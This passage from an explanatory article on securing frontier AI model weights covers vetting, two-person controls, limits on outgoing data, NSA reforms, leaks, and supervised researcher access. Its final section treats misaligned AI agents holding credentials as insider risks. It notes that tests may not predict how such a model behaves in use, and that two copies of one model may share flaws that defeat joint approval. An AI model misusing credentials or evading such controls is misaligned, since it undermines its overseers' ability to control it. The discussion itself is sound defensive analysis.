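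Some of RAND's experts said a company could not secure its weights unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They were just as divided over limiting outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others considered both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

Logs deter only people who fear being caught. Isolated facilities protect against outsiders more than insiders. Thiergart and colleagues propose disconnecting the protected network from the internet, banning wireless devices and cameras from the rooms with access to it, and requiring two authorised people in those rooms at all times. An outsider would then need to get into the building, corrupt a supplier or recruit someone inside. As a company closes the other routes, attackers put more effort into targeting people, so vetting becomes more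 valuable.

Each control also requires the company to trust more people, including those who set the limit on outgoing data, keep the logs, and check and sign the code that runs next to the weights. A researcher could hide a theft in code that a tired reviewer approves, or combine several permitted operations to get data out. Thiergart and colleagues note that current AI chips lack a way to prevent such combinations. The company can reduce these risks by giving these jobs to people who are not custodians and requiring two of them to agree to any change.

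RAND recommends that a company build two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and vetting could supply at most one layer at each level.

### What the NSA changed after Snowden

The National Security Agency adopted several of these controls after 2013. Anne Neuberger, its chief risk officer in the years after the leaks, told AI Frontiers that the agency "had to recognize that trusted insiders could pose real threats". The agency began requiring two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks and decisions about sensitive data. It also monitored staff for unusual behaviour and used independent audits to find breaches of its security rules. In August 2013 its director, Keith Alexander, announced a plan to cut the number of system administrators by about 90 percent, mainly by automating their work.

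The agency struggled to complete these changes. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access or the number allowed to transfer data, and had not fully installed the technology to monitor privileged users. That August the FBI arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who had been taking classified files home for about 20 years, including the three years after Snowden's leaks.

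An AI company could find similar failures by testing its controls. For SL4, RAND recommends that people and automated programs regularly try to smuggle weights out. A company that did this with a dummy model would learn whether its alarms worked and whether anyone responded.

### What laboratories do now

AI companies have described some of their controls, but outsiders can verify few of them. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to its weights and had begun to limit the data that could leave the systems storing them. The restricted clusters that Amodei described this autumn seem to go further, and OpenAI has separate stores for sensitive work.

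The most recent account of physical security is Constantin's summary of a Financial Times article of 24 November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices, and has different access rules for areas where staff meet visitors. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic told the newspaper that it has strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring.

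The newspaper relied partly on people familiar with the companies' plans, who had reasons to make the security sound good. Turnstiles and closed buildings also protect conversations and screens more than weights, which a thief would most likely copy over a network.

None of this amounts to SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* acknowledges that the best current practice at frontier companies falls short of it. The institute, which hosts the group behind the draft standard, expects AI to automate much of AI research before any company reaches SL5.

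### What the controls cost in research speed

Besides slowing individual researchers, the sealed machines in the draft SL5 standard could prevent some kinds of training. Thiergart and colleagues would keep each set of sealed machines in a single building and limit the data that leaves it. Companies that spread one training run over several data centres exchange far more data between them than the limit would allow, so staff would have to carry encrypted drives from site to site instead. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some training might work if the sites exchanged updates this way once a day, but concede that distributed training may prove infeasible.

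The secure rooms would also make collaboration harder. Nobody could use a phone, camera or video call in them, so researchers in different cities could discuss a result only by typing while they looked at it on the protected network. In *Security*, Thiergart said that dividing information as strictly as government programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity by a prohibitive amount.

The experts RAND consulted gave widely varying estimates of these costs and disagreed most about the strictest levels. As a rough calculation, if 400 researchers each cost $500,000 a year and the controls made them 10 percent slower, the company would lose $20 million a year, more than the highest first-year estimate for clearing 200 people ($18 million). Vetting could therefore seem cheaper to a company that wanted to avoid changing how its researchers work, even though the technical controls would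 protect the weights against many more kinds of attack.

### When an outside researcher has a copy

Vetting is one of several protections inside a laboratory, but a company loses almost all the others once it has sent the weights to a university.

| Protection | Employee in the laboratory | Outside researcher on the company's machines | Outside researcher with a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
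| Vetting and contract | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two-person approval | For every transfer of the weights | For every transfer of the weights | Once, before the download |
| Limit on outgoing data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Logs that the company can read | Yes | Yes | No |
| Power to end access | Yes | Yes, except to results already taken away | No |
| Isolated facility | If the company builds one | If the company builds one | If the university builds one |

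Both leaks that RAND counted began with copies that a company had shared. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and someone posted the weights online within about a week. Mistral's chief executive blamed its leak on an employee of a customer that had received early access. These cases show how little a company can do once a copy is on someone else's computer. Neither company had vetted recipients nearly as thoroughly as a clearance would, so the leaks do not show how researchers vetted to that standard would behave.

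Vetting the named researchers would also miss many people who could reach the copy. Suppose a company sends its weights to 50 university groups, each with six researchers and four people who administer the computers. That makes 500 people, more than the 440 inside the company. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the weights in any year, the five-year risk would be 22 percent, not counting hackers. University computers are usually easier to break into than an AI company's, and a hacker could target the least secure of the 50 groups.

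A contract can make researchers more careful. The company can also put a hidden mark in each copy of the weights to trace a leak to the recipient, as Mistral's chief executive said his company had done. But a court can't retrieve weights from the internet, and a university couldn't pay for the damage that a dangerous model might do. A mark also wouldn't deter someone who, like Edward Snowden, is willing to be identified as the source.

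### Access without a copy

The middle course is to let researchers study the model while the weights stay on the company's machines. They could query it remotely, send in code for the company to check and run next to the weights, or work under supervision in the company's offices. The US Census Bureau already gives outside researchers similar access to confidential records. They pass a background check, work in secure centres or through other controlled systems, and take away only results that staff have reviewed.

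This arrangement would suit most tests of what a model can do, because a tester needs only its answers, but it would be harder for people who study how the model computes them. Suppose a model has 100 layers and produces 10,000 two-byte numbers in each layer for every token. The numbers for one token would total two million bytes and take 16 seconds to send out under the one-megabit limit. Those for a 1,000-token document would take about four and a half hours. Researchers would have to do the analysis on the company's machines and take away only a summary, which is workable if they know in advance what to look for. Exploratory work would suffer more, because researchers may notice an unexpected pattern only by looking through the raw numbers.

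Supervised access would also rule out or restrict research that depends on a lasting, private copy of the model. Researchers could not repeat an experiment after the company had withdrawn the model. They could study how well it runs on unusual hardware only if the company had that hardware. They could retrain it on sealed machines to see how easily a thief could remove its safeguards, but only if the company agreed and supplied enough computing power.

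The company would also see every experiment and could refuse access to someone who planned to embarrass it. An independent body could choose the researchers and run the machines instead, but thieves could then steal the weights from that body as well. Supervision would not stop visitors from remembering dangerous answers or collecting enough answers to train an imitation. But because visitors could not easily copy the weights, the company could vet them less strictly than people who receive a copy. It could then admit more of them, including foreign researchers who could never get a clearance.

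### AI agents that hold credentials

AI companies increasingly let AI agents write code and run experiments with their own credentials, and an agent has no past for an investigator to examine. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues point out in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) that most government rules on insider risk refer to people and may not cover AI models. For models that agencies use in sensitive work, they propose adversarial tests, continuous monitoring, and controls that limit the damage if both fail. They acknowledge that a model's misbehaviour in tests doesn't necessarily predict what it will do in use. A limit on outgoing data works on an agent as well as on a person, but two-person authorisation may not, because two copies of the same model are likely to share the same flaws. A person should therefore give at least one approval. Outsiders can also compromise an agent through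 its software. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a think tank, reports that the security firm Koi.ai found 824 harmful or unauthorised add-ons among about 10,700 in one marketplace for agents. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models as a distinct kind of insider, but leave defences designed specifically against them to later versions of their standard.
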